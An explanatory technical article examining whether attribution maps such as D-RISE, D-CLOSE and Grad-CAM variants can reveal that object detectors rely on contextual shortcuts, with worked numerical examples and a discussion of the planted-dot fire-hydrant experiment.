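# Attribution maps for object detectors: can they show that a detector relies on shortcuts?

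## What a detector outputs, what an attribution map shows, and what counts as a shortcut

An object detector is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes an image and lists the objects in it and their locations. Self-driving cars, for example, use detectors to find pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. An attribution map, also called a saliency map or heat map, is an overlay on the input image that colours each region by how much it contributed to one of the network's outputs. Engineers use these maps to check whether a detector relied on the pedestrian itself to detect a pedestrian, or on something nearby that usually appears with pedestrians. The maps are popular, but it is less clear that they can answer this question.

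### From a street image to a handful of boxes

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines a detector's output for an image as a set of triples (b, c, s). Here b = (x, y, w, h) gives the position, width and height of a rectangular box, c is a class from a fixed list, such as "person" or "car", and s is a confidence score between 0 and 1. Each triple is one detection. If a photograph from a car's front camera shows a pedestrian on the pavement, two parked cars and a cyclist, a perfect result has four detections.

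The network first produces many proposals, candidate boxes that mostly overlap one another or contain nothing of interest, and then narrows them down to four. R-CNN, an influential detector from 2014, started from about 2,000 per image. In *Ultralytics YOLO26*, Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe their own current detector, in which one output branch produces 8,400. In *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020) write each proposal as a vector that contains the corners of the box and a probability for every class. Some detectors add an objectness score, the probability that the box contains an object of any class.

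Thresholding then discards proposals with low confidence. This still leaves many boxes around the same pedestrian, each a few pixels off from the next, which most detectors remove with non-maximum suppression. This procedure keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box that overlaps it too much, and repeats with the highest-scoring box that remains.

"Too much" needs a number, and the standard one is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

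IoU = shared area / (area of A + area of B − shared area)

The IoU runs from 0 for boxes that do not touch to 1 for identical boxes. In an example from *VerifIoU* (2024), a paper on the robustness of detectors, boxes with areas of 6 and 9 share an area of 1, so their IoU is 1/14, or about 0.07. Suppose two proposals for our pedestrian are each 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and are 5 pixels apart horizontally. They share 3,500 pixels and together cover 4,500, so their IoU is 0.78. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* gives 0.7 as the typical cut-off for proposals, so the detector would discard the lower-scoring box.

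Detectors organise these steps differently, which matters here because some explanation methods work on only one kind of detector. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN generate proposals first and then classify and adjust each one. One-stage detectors, such as the YOLO family, predict boxes and classes over the whole image in a single pass. Transformer detectors predict a set of objects and, according to the survey of earlier work in *RT-DETRv4* (2025), do not use non-maximum suppression. Most convolutional detectors still need it, according to Jocher and colleagues, although YOLO26 also has a branch that works without it and outputs at most 300 detections.

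### What goes into an attribution map

An attribution map for an image of h by w pixels is a grid of h by w numbers, each of which represents how much one pixel influenced the network towards a particular output. Most methods are "post-hoc", meaning that they work on a finished network without changing it. The overview *xAI-CV* (2025) separates methods that analyse signals inside the network from methods that alter the input and observe the result.

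Perturbation methods alter parts of the image and measure how the detector's output changes. Say the detector gives our pedestrian a confidence of 0.92. If a grey square covers the head and shoulders, the confidence drops to 0.35. If the square covers a shop window across the street instead, the confidence drops only to 0.91. The drops, 0.57 and 0.01, become the map's values for those two regions. Repeating this with a sliding square, or with thousands of random masks, fills in the rest of the map. The procedure needs only the detector's inputs and outputs, so it works even on proprietary systems. However, it is slow, and because grey squares are unusual in street scenes, some of the drop may be a response to the square rather than to the loss of what it covered.

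Gradient methods run the network once, then use derivatives to calculate how much the output would change for a small change in each pixel or activation (an intermediate number that the network computes). Grad-CAM, a widely used example, combines derivatives and activations at one chosen layer. These methods are fast but need access to the network's internals. Another limitation is that a derivative describes the effect of a tiny change, while an engineer usually wants to know what would happen if the pavement were gone. Petsiuk and colleagues consider perturbation more intuitive because it directly measures the effect of removing something and needs no rules of thumb for passing importance back through the layers. Their point seems right, although they were introducing a perturbation method of their own.

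Researchers developed most of these techniques for image classifiers, which assign a label to a whole image. In *Explaining What Machines See*, Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad (2025) still found work on explaining detectors scarce by comparison. The techniques do not carry over directly, because a classifier's map explains one number, such as the probability of "pedestrian", while a detector outputs thousands of proposals with several numbers each. If an image contains two people, a map for the class "person" does not explain the detection of either one. That requires an instance-specific map, which explains a single detected object.

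Both the class and the position of the box need explaining. Hiding the pedestrian's feet might leave the class probability unchanged but make the box end at the knees, and a map for the class alone would not show this. Perturbing the image by hiding part of it also changes the whole set of proposals, so the box under study may have no exact counterpart in the second run. Before measuring any change, the experimenter has to choose which new proposal to compare with the old detection. D-RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, offers one way to choose.

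A map can also be unfaithful, meaning that it reflects what looks sensible to a person more than what the network used. If a detector relies on the kerb to find the pedestrians beside it, a map that highlights a pedestrian's silhouette is unfaithful, however sensible it looks. A faithful map would highlight the kerb, which a person might mistake for an error in the map. *PIEDet* (2026), which proposes a detector with built-in explanations, argues that faithfulness is hard to guarantee for post-hoc maps in general because the explanation procedure is separate from the detector's own decision process. This objection is weaker for perturbation methods, which at least record how the detector itself responds, though only to images with pieces missing.

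### When context becomes a shortcut

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In a toy example, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement. When the shapes were moved to other positions, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to use their location instead of their appearance.

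At least three rules would have solved the original task: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three fit the training images, and any test images of the same kind, equally well. Only images that differ systematically, with positions or sizes scrambled, can distinguish between the rules.

In photographs, an object's surroundings offer the same opportunity. Geirhos and colleagues cite classifiers that recognise cows on grass but fail on cows at the beach. For a detector, context means everything in the image outside the object in question, and using it is not in itself a fault. People also recognise things faster in their expected settings, though they suffer much less than networks when the setting is missing. Petsiuk and colleagues found maps in which the tap contributed to the detection of a sink, and ski poles to the detection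 of skis, and both are hard to object to. A distant pedestrian may be a blur a few pixels wide, and the pavement underneath is reasonable evidence that it is a person.

The pavement is a shortcut if the detector fails without it, for instance when the same person steps into the road. The natural way to test this is to change the scene. In *Mitigating Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection using Mask Pooling*, Son, Almutairi and Kusari (2025) tested whether a detector still finds a car when there is no road. They cut the labelled objects out of Cityscapes, a collection of urban street images, and blended them into unrelated background photographs. They measured accuracy with mAP50, a score from 0 to 100 that counts a detection as correct only if its IoU with the labelled box is at least 0.5. A standard detector scored 65.4 on the original images and averaged 43.1 on the altered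 ones.

The 22-point loss should not be attributed entirely to missing context, because cut-out objects also have unnatural edges and the wrong lighting, which could confuse even a detector that doesn't rely on roads. The same experiment tested a variant that received the true outlines of the objects as an extra input, which let one early step of the network separate objects from background. Its score also fell, from 73.6 to 59.8. Some of that drop may come from background information leaking in at later layers, but some is probably due to the pasting. The standard detector still lost clearly more, and an ordinary test would not have revealed that loss.

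The reason is that people normally make test sets by collecting one large body of images and splitting it at random, so whatever occurs together in the training images also occurs together in the test images. Suppose 98 of every 100 pedestrians in the collection are on a pavement. A detector that finds all of those and misses everyone in the road will find 98 per cent of the pedestrians in the test, and the 2 per cent it misses are the people a car is most likely to hit. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, make the same point about image classifiers, and add that the images used to choose between candidate models often share the correlation too, so scores stay high throughout development. Collecting more data of the same kind does not help much. Geirhos and colleagues observe that even very large datasets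 usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts.

### From a bright region to a claim about reliance

Attribution maps are attractive here because they seem to reveal a shortcut without requiring photographs of pedestrians in places where they seldom appear. The reasoning is that the detector relies on the surroundings if the important regions lie outside the box, and on the object if they lie inside it. A manufacturer citing maps in a safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use) would rely mostly on the second inference.

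Son, Almutairi and Kusari (2024) reason in the first direction in *Quantifying Context Bias in Domain Adaptation*. They trained a YOLOv4 detector on sunny scenes from a driving simulator, ran it on cloudy ones, and made an attribution map. The map was brightest on the road in front of the vehicles, so they concluded that the model was focusing on the road rather than the vehicles. When they then masked the road in a simulated image, a detector found only one of the four vehicles, down from three. This is weak support for their conclusion, because the detector in this test was a YOLOv8 rather than the YOLOv4 they had mapped, and the example is a single image. They also ran a third detector on real street images and set its internal activations over the road to zero. This hurt detection more than doing the same to the sky, especially for small vehicles. That is better evidence that the detector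 depends on the road, but each activation draws on a patch of the image, so erasing the activations right next to a small car may also erase some information about the car.

The second half of the reasoning has a geometrical weakness, because a rectangular box that encloses a pedestrian also contains pavement and wall around the legs and above the shoulders. When Petsiuk and colleagues checked where their maps peaked for a YOLOv3 detector, the peak was inside the labelled box for 97 per cent of detections but inside the object's outline for only 85 per cent. So for roughly one detection in eight, the most important point on the map was in the box but off the object.

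A shortcut can also be on the object itself. Geirhos and colleagues show a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, which standard networks classify as an elephant. The misleading cue covers the animal, so a perfectly faithful map would put all the importance on the cat. Conversely, a map that highlights the tap above a sink correctly shows that the detector uses context, but it doesn't show whether the detector would miss a sink without a tap.

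Both halves also depend on the map being faithful, which nobody can establish by looking at it. To check, an experimenter needs independent evidence of what the detector used. The most direct way to get it is to add an artificial mark to the training images, let the detector learn from it, and then see whether the map highlights the mark.

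## D-RISE and the blue dot on the fire hydrants

Petsiuk and colleagues ran such a test in the paper that introduced D-RISE (Detector Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation). They put a blue dot on one corner of every fire hydrant in a training set, trained a detector on the marked images, and checked whether the D-RISE maps highlighted the dot. How informative the result is depends on how D-RISE combines thousands of detector runs into a single map.

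### From random masks to a map

D-RISE hides random parts of an image, runs the detector on what is left, and records how closely the output matches the detection being explained. It does this thousands of times, and regions that were usually visible when the match was close get high values in the attribution map. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) had already used the same masks to explain image classifiers.

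Each mask starts as a grid of 16 by 16 cells, and the program randomly keeps each cell with probability 0.5 or hides it. The program then stretches the grid to slightly more than the size of the image, blending neighbouring cells into each other, and cuts out an image-sized piece at a random offset. On a photograph of 640 by 480 pixels, a cell covers 40 by 30 pixels and the stretched grid measures 680 by 510. Multiplying the photograph by the mask leaves the kept areas unchanged, turns the hidden areas black and dims the strips in between. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko hid soft patches instead of single pixels because slight changes to scattered pixels can cause large, unwarranted changes in a network's scores, and because there are so many ways to hide individual pixels that sampling them well would take far more masks.

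The detector then processes each masked image and returns its proposals, each with a box L, an objectness score O and a list of class probabilities P. D-RISE compares every proposal j with the target t, which is the detection to explain:

s(t, j) = IoU(Lₜ, Lⱼ) × cos(Pₜ, Pⱼ) × Oⱼ

cos(Pₜ, Pⱼ) = (Pₜ · Pⱼ) / (‖Pₜ‖ ‖Pⱼ‖)

The cosine is 1 if the two lists of class probabilities have the same proportions and 0 if they have no class in common. Suppose the target is a fire hydrant, with probability 1 for that class and 0 for the rest. In one masked image, a proposal has an IoU of 0.80 with the target's box, probabilities of 0.82 for "fire hydrant" and 0.18 for "bottle", and an objectness of 0.92. The cosine is 0.98, so the similarity is 0.80 × 0.98 × 0.92 = 0.72. Petsiuk and colleagues chose a product because it works like a logical "and", so a proposal scores low if either its location or its class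 is wrong.

The proposal most similar to the target gives the mask its weight w, and the map H is the sum of all the masks multiplied by their weights:

wᵢ = the largest s(t, j) among the proposals for masked image i

H(x) = Σ wᵢ Mᵢ(x)

Here Mᵢ(x) is the value of mask i at pixel x, which is 1 where the pixel is fully visible and 0 where it is black. The sum runs over 5,000 masks by default. On the graphics processor that Petsiuk and colleagues used in 2020, processing one image took about 70 seconds with YOLOv3 and 170 with Faster R-CNN, or 14 and 34 milliseconds per masked copy. That time covers every detection in the image, because the same detector runs are used for all of them.

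The similarity score can stay high when a detection weakens or disappears. Faster R-CNN gives no objectness score, so Petsiuk and colleagues leave that factor out. Without it, a proposal with class probabilities of 0.45 and 0.05 scores as high as one with 0.90 and 0.10, because the cosine depends only on their proportions. Unless the class probabilities include an entry for "no object", a mask that halves the detector's confidence may not show up in the map. Taking the maximum over all proposals also means that a neighbouring object can match the target. If a mask blacks out one pedestrian in a group, the next person's box may still overlap the target's with an IoU of 0.3, and the mask gets a weight of nearly 0.3 although the target has disappeared.

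### Why irrelevant pixels are not zero

Four masks are enough to show how the scores are calculated for an image divided into the hydrant, the dot and the background. The mask that keeps the hydrant and the dot has the weight 0.72 from the example above. Keeping only the hydrant gives 0.20, keeping only the dot gives 0.40, and keeping only the background gives 0. Each region's score is the average weight of the masks that leave it visible. The hydrant scores (0.72 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.46, the dot scores (0.72 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.56, and the background scores 0. The map is brightest on the dot, which is correct for this imaginary detector because it does better with the dot alone than with the hydrant alone.

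The last step, dividing by how often each region was visible, comes from RISE, which defines a pixel's importance as the average score over the masks that keep it. The D-RISE formula omits this division.

The background scored 0 only because none of these four masks showed it together with another region. Random masks often show them together. There are eight ways to keep or hide three regions, and if the background makes no difference, each of the four weights occurs twice, once with the background visible and once with it hidden.

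| Region | Sum of weights when visible | Average when visible | Average when hidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrant | 1.84 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Dot | 2.24 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Background | 1.32 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |

The background now has a sum of 1.32 despite having no effect, because it collects credit from every mask in which the hydrant or the dot was visible too. In general, with N masks and keep probability p, an irrelevant pixel is visible in about pN of them. The average weight of those masks is the same as the average weight w̄ of all masks, so

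H(irrelevant pixel) ≈ p × N × w̄

With 5,000 masks and an average weight of 0.33, this floor is 825, compared with 1,150 for the hydrant and 1,400 for the dot. Dividing by pN brings the values back to 0.33, 0.46 and 0.56, but the floor remains because all three shrink by the same factor.

This does no harm in a picture, because plotting software usually paints the lowest value blue and the highest red. It does matter when someone sums the map to calculate the share of importance outside the box. Suppose a box covers 5 per cent of the image, and the map has a value of 0.56 everywhere inside it and the floor value of 0.33 everywhere else. Nothing outside the box has any effect, yet 92 per cent of the map's total lies there. An engineer could easily conclude that the detector hardly uses the objects it detects.

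Published figures show signs of this. *D-CRISP* (Andres and Del Ser, 2025) calculated how much of the total of D-RISE maps fell inside the box for a YOLOv8 detector. The share was 4.9 per cent for small objects, 28.8 per cent for medium ones and 65.6 per cent for large ones, roughly as expected if the maps were nearly flat and the share depended mostly on the size of the box. The paper also reduced the number of masks from 5,000 to 500. This made the maps worse, with the brightest point falling inside the box for 73.6 per cent of detections instead of 91.1 per cent, but the average share inside the box stayed at 13.2 per cent. The share is probably measuring the floor, since it didn't change when the peak moved off the object more often.

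There is a simple repair, which Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues (2020), in *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models*, derived for RISE. They subtract the average score when a pixel is hidden from the average when it is visible, as in the last column of the table:

importance(x) = (1/N) Σ wᵢ × (Mᵢ(x) − p) / (p(1 − p))

They prove that a pixel gets exactly 0 if hiding it never changes the score. The repair uses the same masks and scores, so it needs no extra runs. Its derivation doesn't require the scores to come from a classifier, so it should work for D-RISE too. The repair also allows negative values for regions that make the result worse. In a photograph that a classifier labelled "suit", the area around the necktie got negative values, whereas the original method could show only that the necktie mattered less than other areas. Before the repair, values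 ran from 0.016 to 0.023 in one traffic sign's map and from 0.375 to 0.550 in another's, so no single threshold could separate important from unimportant pixels in both.

### The planted dots

The hydrant experiment used images from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects from 80 classes. Petsiuk and colleagues drew a blue circle at the top left corner of every fire hydrant's box and a yellow circle at the top right corner of every stop sign's box. They trained a YOLOv3 detector on these images for 50 epochs (passes through the training set) and tested it on unmarked ones. Average precision, the accuracy score that underlies mAP50, fell by 10.96 per cent for hydrants and 12.69 per cent for stop signs, while it stayed about the same for the other classes. These are relative falls, so a hydrant score of 70 would drop to about 62.

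A map alone cannot provide this independent evidence. The detector had learned to rely on the dots, but only in part, since it kept almost nine-tenths of its accuracy on hydrants and stop signs without the dots.

When they next moved the blue dot well away from the hydrant, the detector reported a fire hydrant in an empty part of the background, and the map for this false detection highlighted the dot. When they moved the yellow dot, the detector mistook a blue sign below a real stop sign for another stop sign, as Petsiuk and colleagues report in the paper's supplement. The map for the false detection highlighted the dot, but the map for the real stop sign in the same photograph did not. A single map for the class "stop sign" would have mixed the two. When they moved the blue dot inside the hydrant's box, the predicted box became narrower, so the detector had apparently also learned to use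 the dot to locate the box's edge.

Another error is harder to interpret. With the dot away from its usual corner, the detector labelled a real hydrant as a bottle. The text of the paper attributes this to the top of the hydrant, which resembles a bottle's, but the caption under the pictures attributes both errors to the dot. Even if the text is right about where the map was bright, the error may still have been caused by the absence of the dot from the corner, where the detector had learned to associate it with hydrants. Testing this would require putting the dot back in its corner and running the detector again, because a map can highlight only what is in the image. Similarly, if a detector misses a pedestrian in the road because there is no pavement underneath, the map cannot highlight the missing pavement.

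Hatakeyama and colleagues partly get round this with masks in five colours, which add colour to the image as well as hiding part of it. One of their classifiers had mistaken a "priority road" sign for "no vehicles". Covering the centre of the sign with red made the correct class more likely, so they suggested that the error came from a missing colour, possibly because the photograph was overexposed. The method is limited because random masks can add a missing colour much more easily than they can add a missing pavement.

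D-RISE also beat two gradient methods on the paper's benchmarks, but the planted dots are better evidence about shortcuts because the experimenters knew which shortcut was available. However, the experimenters describe only a few photographs. They do not count how often the map highlights the dot when the dot caused an error, or how often it does so when the dot played no part. A bright dot in a fixed position is also about the easiest shortcut for a map to reveal. So D-RISE can expose a planted shortcut, but the experiment does not show how often it would miss one.

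### Average maps and missed objects

Each map explains only one detection, and inspecting tens of thousands of maps is impractical, so Petsiuk and colleagues also averaged the maps for each class. They cropped each map to the detection and some of its surroundings, scaled the crops to the same size and took the mean. The average for fire hydrants had a bright spot at the top left corner, and the one for stop signs had a spot at the top right. An engineer who didn't know about the dots could have noticed that something was odd, although Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that they knew what they had planted when they looked at the averages.

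Averaging works well for the dots because they were always in the same place relative to the box. A lamp post that stands to the left of some pedestrians and to the right of others would be blurred and faint in the average, even if the detector relied on it every time.

In the averages for ordinary, unmarked images, the upper body mattered most for the class "person", while for giraffes the importance was spread over the whole animal. For sinks, the area above the box, where the tap is, also mattered, and Petsiuk and colleagues then realised that the annotators had not counted the tap as part of the sink. Apparent reliance on context may therefore result from where the annotators drew the box.

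The YOLOv3 averages cover about 40,000 images with 5,000 masks each. At 70 seconds per image, computing them would take 32 days on a single processor. The Faster R-CNN averages were cut down to 5,000 images with 2,000 masks each.

D-RISE can also produce a map for an object that the detector missed, because the target doesn't have to be one of the detector's own outputs. The experimenter uses the labelled box as the target, sets the objectness and the probability of the correct class to 1, and proceeds as before. In one photograph YOLOv3 missed a backpack, but the map highlighted the backpack's straps. Petsiuk and colleagues conclude that the detector still treated the straps as a sign of a backpack and probably lost the object at a later step, such as non-maximum suppression. An empty map would have suggested that the detector never learned the relevant features.

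This could be very useful for pedestrian detection, where missed people are the errors that matter most. But when the detector misses an object, every mask may have a tiny weight, and the colour scale stretches whatever differences there are. A bright red strap could then mean that similarity rose only from 0.02 to 0.04. Anyone who uses such a map should report the weights alongside it.

When a detector gives an object the wrong label or a badly placed box, one can make a map for the detector's answer and another for the correct answer, then subtract one map from the other. Petsiuk and colleagues used this method to trace an oversized umbrella box to the umbrella's handle, and a television's incorrect "microwave" label to the things around it. The television error may be due to a context shortcut, and moving the television somewhere else would test this.

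### Black patches and small pedestrians

A common worry about perturbation methods is that the detector may be responding to the mask itself. This applies strongly to D-RISE, which blacks out about half of each image. The patches can even create false evidence of an object. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko noted that in a related test, which uncovers an image bit by bit on a blank canvas, a classifier may mistake an oval patch for a balloon.

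Black is not a neutral colour either. A black patch over a pedestrian in dark clothes at night changes very little, so the map may show the person as unimportant only because the mask failed to hide them. In the experiments by Hatakeyama and colleagues, the choice of mask colour clearly changed many of the maps for traffic signs but had less effect on those for ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs.

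D-RISE can also assign importance to a region that the detector doesn't need. Suppose a detector finds a marked hydrant equally well from the hydrant alone, the dot alone, or both, with a similarity of 0.9 each time and 0 when both are hidden. Removing the dot from the full image changes nothing. But half of the masks hide the hydrant, and in those the detector finds it only if the dot is visible, so even the repaired formula gives both the dot and the hydrant an importance of 0.45. Such a map would show that the detector can use the dot, but not that it needs it. The same applies to a map that highlights the pavement under a pedestrian, and a safety case depends on whether the detector needs the pavement.

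The grid is too coarse for small objects. On a camera image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, one cell of a 16 by 16 grid is 120 pixels wide and about 67 tall. A distant pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 tall fits inside one cell, so most masks hide or show the person and the surrounding pavement together. The random offsets prevent visible blocks in the map, but they hardly help to separate things less than a cell's width apart. A default D-RISE map therefore can't show whether the detector used a distant pedestrian or the pavement around them.

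A finer grid makes the maps noisier. Petsiuk and colleagues used 30 by 30 cells for some of their maps, and these had more speckles, which are chance variation. For the hydrant example with 5,000 masks, chance shifts the repaired value of an irrelevant pixel by about 0.01 in either direction, which is small compared with 0.46 for the dot. A finer grid leaves this variation about the same but splits the hydrant into many cells, each with a much smaller effect that is hard to distinguish from the noise. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) describes the same trade-off for RISE. Grids with fewer than about 6 cells per side gave stable but coarse maps, and grids with more than 12 gave noisy ones unless the number of masks exceeded 10,000. Small patches also rarely hide a whole feature, so the network can often use what remains visible.

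Even a very large number of masks does not guarantee a stable result. In *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021), independent runs of RISE with up to 32,768 masks converged on nearly the same map for only 389 of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. That count depends on how similar the maps were required to be, but it is a good reason to run D-RISE at least twice before drawing conclusions from one map. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) tried grids of 8, 16 and 32 cells per side on classifiers that look for defects in manufactured products. The finer grids did not consistently make the maps more faithful, and for one of the four networks they made them much worse, though they were tested on only 50 images, against 200 for the coarsest grid. All three of these studies concern classifiers, but I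 see no reason to expect detectors to be easier.

### Finer masks and faster maps

Later methods keep D-RISE's similarity measure but change the masks. In *Towards Better Explanations for Object Detection*, Truong, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) found that D-RISE gave good maps only when they tuned its settings to the shape of each object. Such tuning is impractical for thousands of detections, and risky if the person doing it stops when the map looks sensible. Their method, D-CLOSE, uses the same settings for all objects. It hides superpixels, which are small patches of similar colour whose edges tend to follow the edges of objects. It uses 800 masks for each of five patch sizes, ranging from 150 to 2,400 patches per image.

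D-CLOSE makes a map for each patch size, divides each pixel by how often it was visible, and combines the five maps by repeated addition and multiplication. As a side effect, the multiplication lowers irrelevant pixels relative to relevant ones. If a relevant pixel has the value 0.56 in all five maps and an irrelevant one has 0.33, the ratio between them grows from 1.7 to about 4.2. This fits the results Truong and colleagues got when they added the steps one by one. The share of the map's total inside the box was 12.3 per cent with superpixels alone, rose only to 13.4 per cent with the division, and reached 35.5 per cent with the multiplication. The maps look much more focused, but much of the gain may come from the arithmetic rather than from better information about the detector.

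With a YOLOX detector, D-CLOSE took 70 seconds per object and D-RISE took 98.67. Much of the saving comes from using 4,000 masks instead of 5,000. Truong and colleagues also found a false detection, in which YOLOX detected a bench where the annotators had not labelled one. The map was brightest on the ground, not on the wooden planks above it.

Superpixels can make shortcuts harder to spot. Because the patches follow the outlines of objects, the map does too, and it looks as if the detector had recognised the whole object even if it used only a corner of one patch. Andres and Del Ser give the example of a person reflected in a mirror. The superpixel methods tended to highlight the entire mirror, although the person took up less than about 30 per cent of it, while D-RISE concentrated more on the head. Their own method, D-CRISP, combines superpixel masks with random ones, which make up a quarter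 of the total in its best setting. With only 500 masks, the brightest point of its maps still fell inside the box for 91.5 per cent of detections, about the same as D-RISE with 5,000. One set of random masks, which took about 78 seconds to make, can also be reused for every image, whereas superpixels have to be recomputed to follow the content of each new photograph.

None of this is fast enough for video. At 70 seconds per frame, ten seconds of driving at ten frames per second would take almost two hours. In *Real-Time Incremental Explanations for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, Calderón-Peña, Chockler and Kelly (2024) avoid most of this computation by running D-RISE only on the first frame. Their method, INCX, uses a tracking program to follow each object from frame to frame, then shifts and scales the first map to match changes in the object's box. In each frame, it also searches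 for a threshold that lets the detector still find the object when only the pixels whose map values exceed it remain visible.

Calderón-Peña and colleagues tested INCX on four collections of driving video with three detectors, including the transformer RT-DETR. D-RISE took between 40 and 277 seconds, and INCX took between 1 and 39 seconds. They describe INCX as two orders of magnitude faster in most cases, but by their own figures it was more than 100 times faster in only one of the twelve combinations and about 6 to 60 times faster in the others. If the times are per frame, as they seem to be, even the fastest is too slow for a camera that takes ten pictures a second.

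The shifted maps correlated with fresh D-RISE maps at between 0.82 and 0.96. But the D-RISE maps in this comparison used only 1,000 masks and a grid of 4 by 4 cells. On a frame of 1,280 by 720 pixels, each cell is 320 by 180 pixels, larger than most vehicles in a street scene, and two maps that coarse will correlate easily. The sets of pixels above the threshold agreed less well. For Faster R-CNN on one of the collections, they overlapped on average in only a third of their combined area.

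INCX moves the map along with the box, which assumes that the detector keeps using the same cues. For finding shortcuts, this assumption is a bigger problem than INCX's speed. Calderón-Peña and colleagues also assume that the object is rigid and does not rotate, which suits cars better than people. Suppose the first frame shows a pedestrian on the pavement, and the map is bright on the person and the kerb. When the person steps into the road, INCX moves the kerb's bright patch with them and lays it over bare asphalt. The threshold search runs the detector again and can still find enough pixels for a detection, but the map itself contains no new measurement when the context changes.

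## Adapting Grad-CAM so that it explains one box

Grad-CAM, the best-known gradient method, needs only one detector run and one backward pass to calculate the derivatives, while D-RISE is slow because it needs thousands of runs. But Grad-CAM was designed for classifiers, and on a detector it can highlight objects unrelated to the detection being explained. In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) used it to explain why a YOLOv2 detector had found the right-most of three boats in a photograph, and the map highlighted all three.

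The detector might have used the other two boats as evidence, since boats often lie in groups. An engineer looking for shortcuts would want to know about this reliance on context. But an averaging step in Grad-CAM's formula can also make it highlight all three boats when the other two don't affect the detection.

### How averaging loses the location

A convolutional layer outputs a stack of grids called channels. Each channel responds to one kind of pattern, and each activation in it measures how strongly that pattern appears at one position. Let Aᵏᵢⱼ be the activation of channel k at row i and column j, and let y be the confidence of the detection. Grad-CAM averages the derivatives of y over all Z positions of a channel, which gives the channel a single weight, and then adds up the weighted channels:

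αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Gᵢⱼ = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aᵏᵢⱼ)

The "max" replaces negative values with 0. Enlarging G to the size of the image produces the map.

Suppose a layer has one channel that responds to boat hulls, on a 2-by-2 grid. Three positions contain a boat, and the fourth contains water with some hull-like ripples. The confidence for the right-hand boat depends strongly on the activation at that boat's position, less on the activation at the water, and not at all on the activations at the other boats.

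| Position | Activation | Gradient | Averaged gradient × activation | Own gradient × activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left boat | 5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Middle boat | 4 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Water | 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Right boat | 5 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

The average gradient is (0 + 0 + 0.4 + 0.8) / 4 = 0.3. Grad-CAM multiplies every activation by this number, so the left boat gets the same importance as the right one, although slightly changing the left boat's activation would not affect the detection. The two irrelevant boats receive 2.7 of the map's total of 4.8, while the water, the only context that matters, gets the lowest value. An engineer would wrongly conclude that the detector uses the neighbouring boats and largely ignores the water.

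Zhao and Chan (2023), in *ODAM*, trace the problem to Grad-CAM's assumption that the score depends only on each channel's total activation, wherever in the image it occurs. This fairly describes many classifiers, which average their last grid of activations before choosing a label. But a detector has to output a location, so its score for one boat depends on activations in particular places.

### Keeping the gradient at each position

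The obvious repair is to skip the averaging. Saha and colleagues multiply each activation by the derivative at its own position and call the result DetGrad-CAM:

G̃ᵢⱼ = max(0, Σₖ (∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ) × Aᵏᵢⱼ)

In the last column of the table, the other boats drop to 0 and the water rises to 0.8. Each product is also easy to interpret as an estimate of how much the confidence would fall if that activation went to 0. The estimate is exact only if the confidence changes in proportion to the activation, which is rarely true over such a large change. Saha and colleagues considered the new maps better than Grad-CAM's, based on a few example pictures.

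DetGrad-CAM does not assume where the evidence should be, so a distant cue can appear in the map as easily as the object. It can still miss a shortcut if the detector has two cues and needs only one. Suppose the confidence is the larger of two signals, 0.9 from a pedestrian and 0.8 from the pavement. A tiny change to the pavement's signal does not change the confidence, so its gradient is 0 and the pavement is dark in the map. Yet the pavement alone could produce a false detection with a confidence of 0.8. D-RISE tends to make the opposite error and assign importance to both cues.

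Discarding negative values is a bigger problem for pedestrian detection. Suppose a detector has learned that people seldom stand on asphalt, so the road around a pedestrian lowers the confidence from 0.9 to 0.4. The products for the road are negative, the formula sets them to 0, and the map looks as if the road had no effect. A shortcut that an engineer would be looking for is therefore missing from the map. Plotting the negative values in a second colour instead of setting them to 0 would reveal it.

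Zhao and Chan tried something similar for the edges of boxes. Ten people ranked four versions of each map. The version with only positive values ranked best on average, at 2.06, against 2.39 for the version that showed positive and negative values in different colours. The participants judged how well each version explained the predicted box, so the result is mainly about readability and is not a good reason to discard negative values when investigating a missed pedestrian.

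Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM keeps Grad-CAM's channel weights but restores the location by also weighting each position by the size of the gradient there, so the two irrelevant boats again get 0. The later Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM++, which experimenters have since tried on a detector with a planted square, builds on Grad-CAM++, a variant that ignores negative gradients and takes a weighted average of the rest. Neither version gives a position extra weight just for being close to the box. But the ++ version still discards evidence against a detection, and it does so earlier in the calculation, so plotting the final negative values no longer recovers that evidence.

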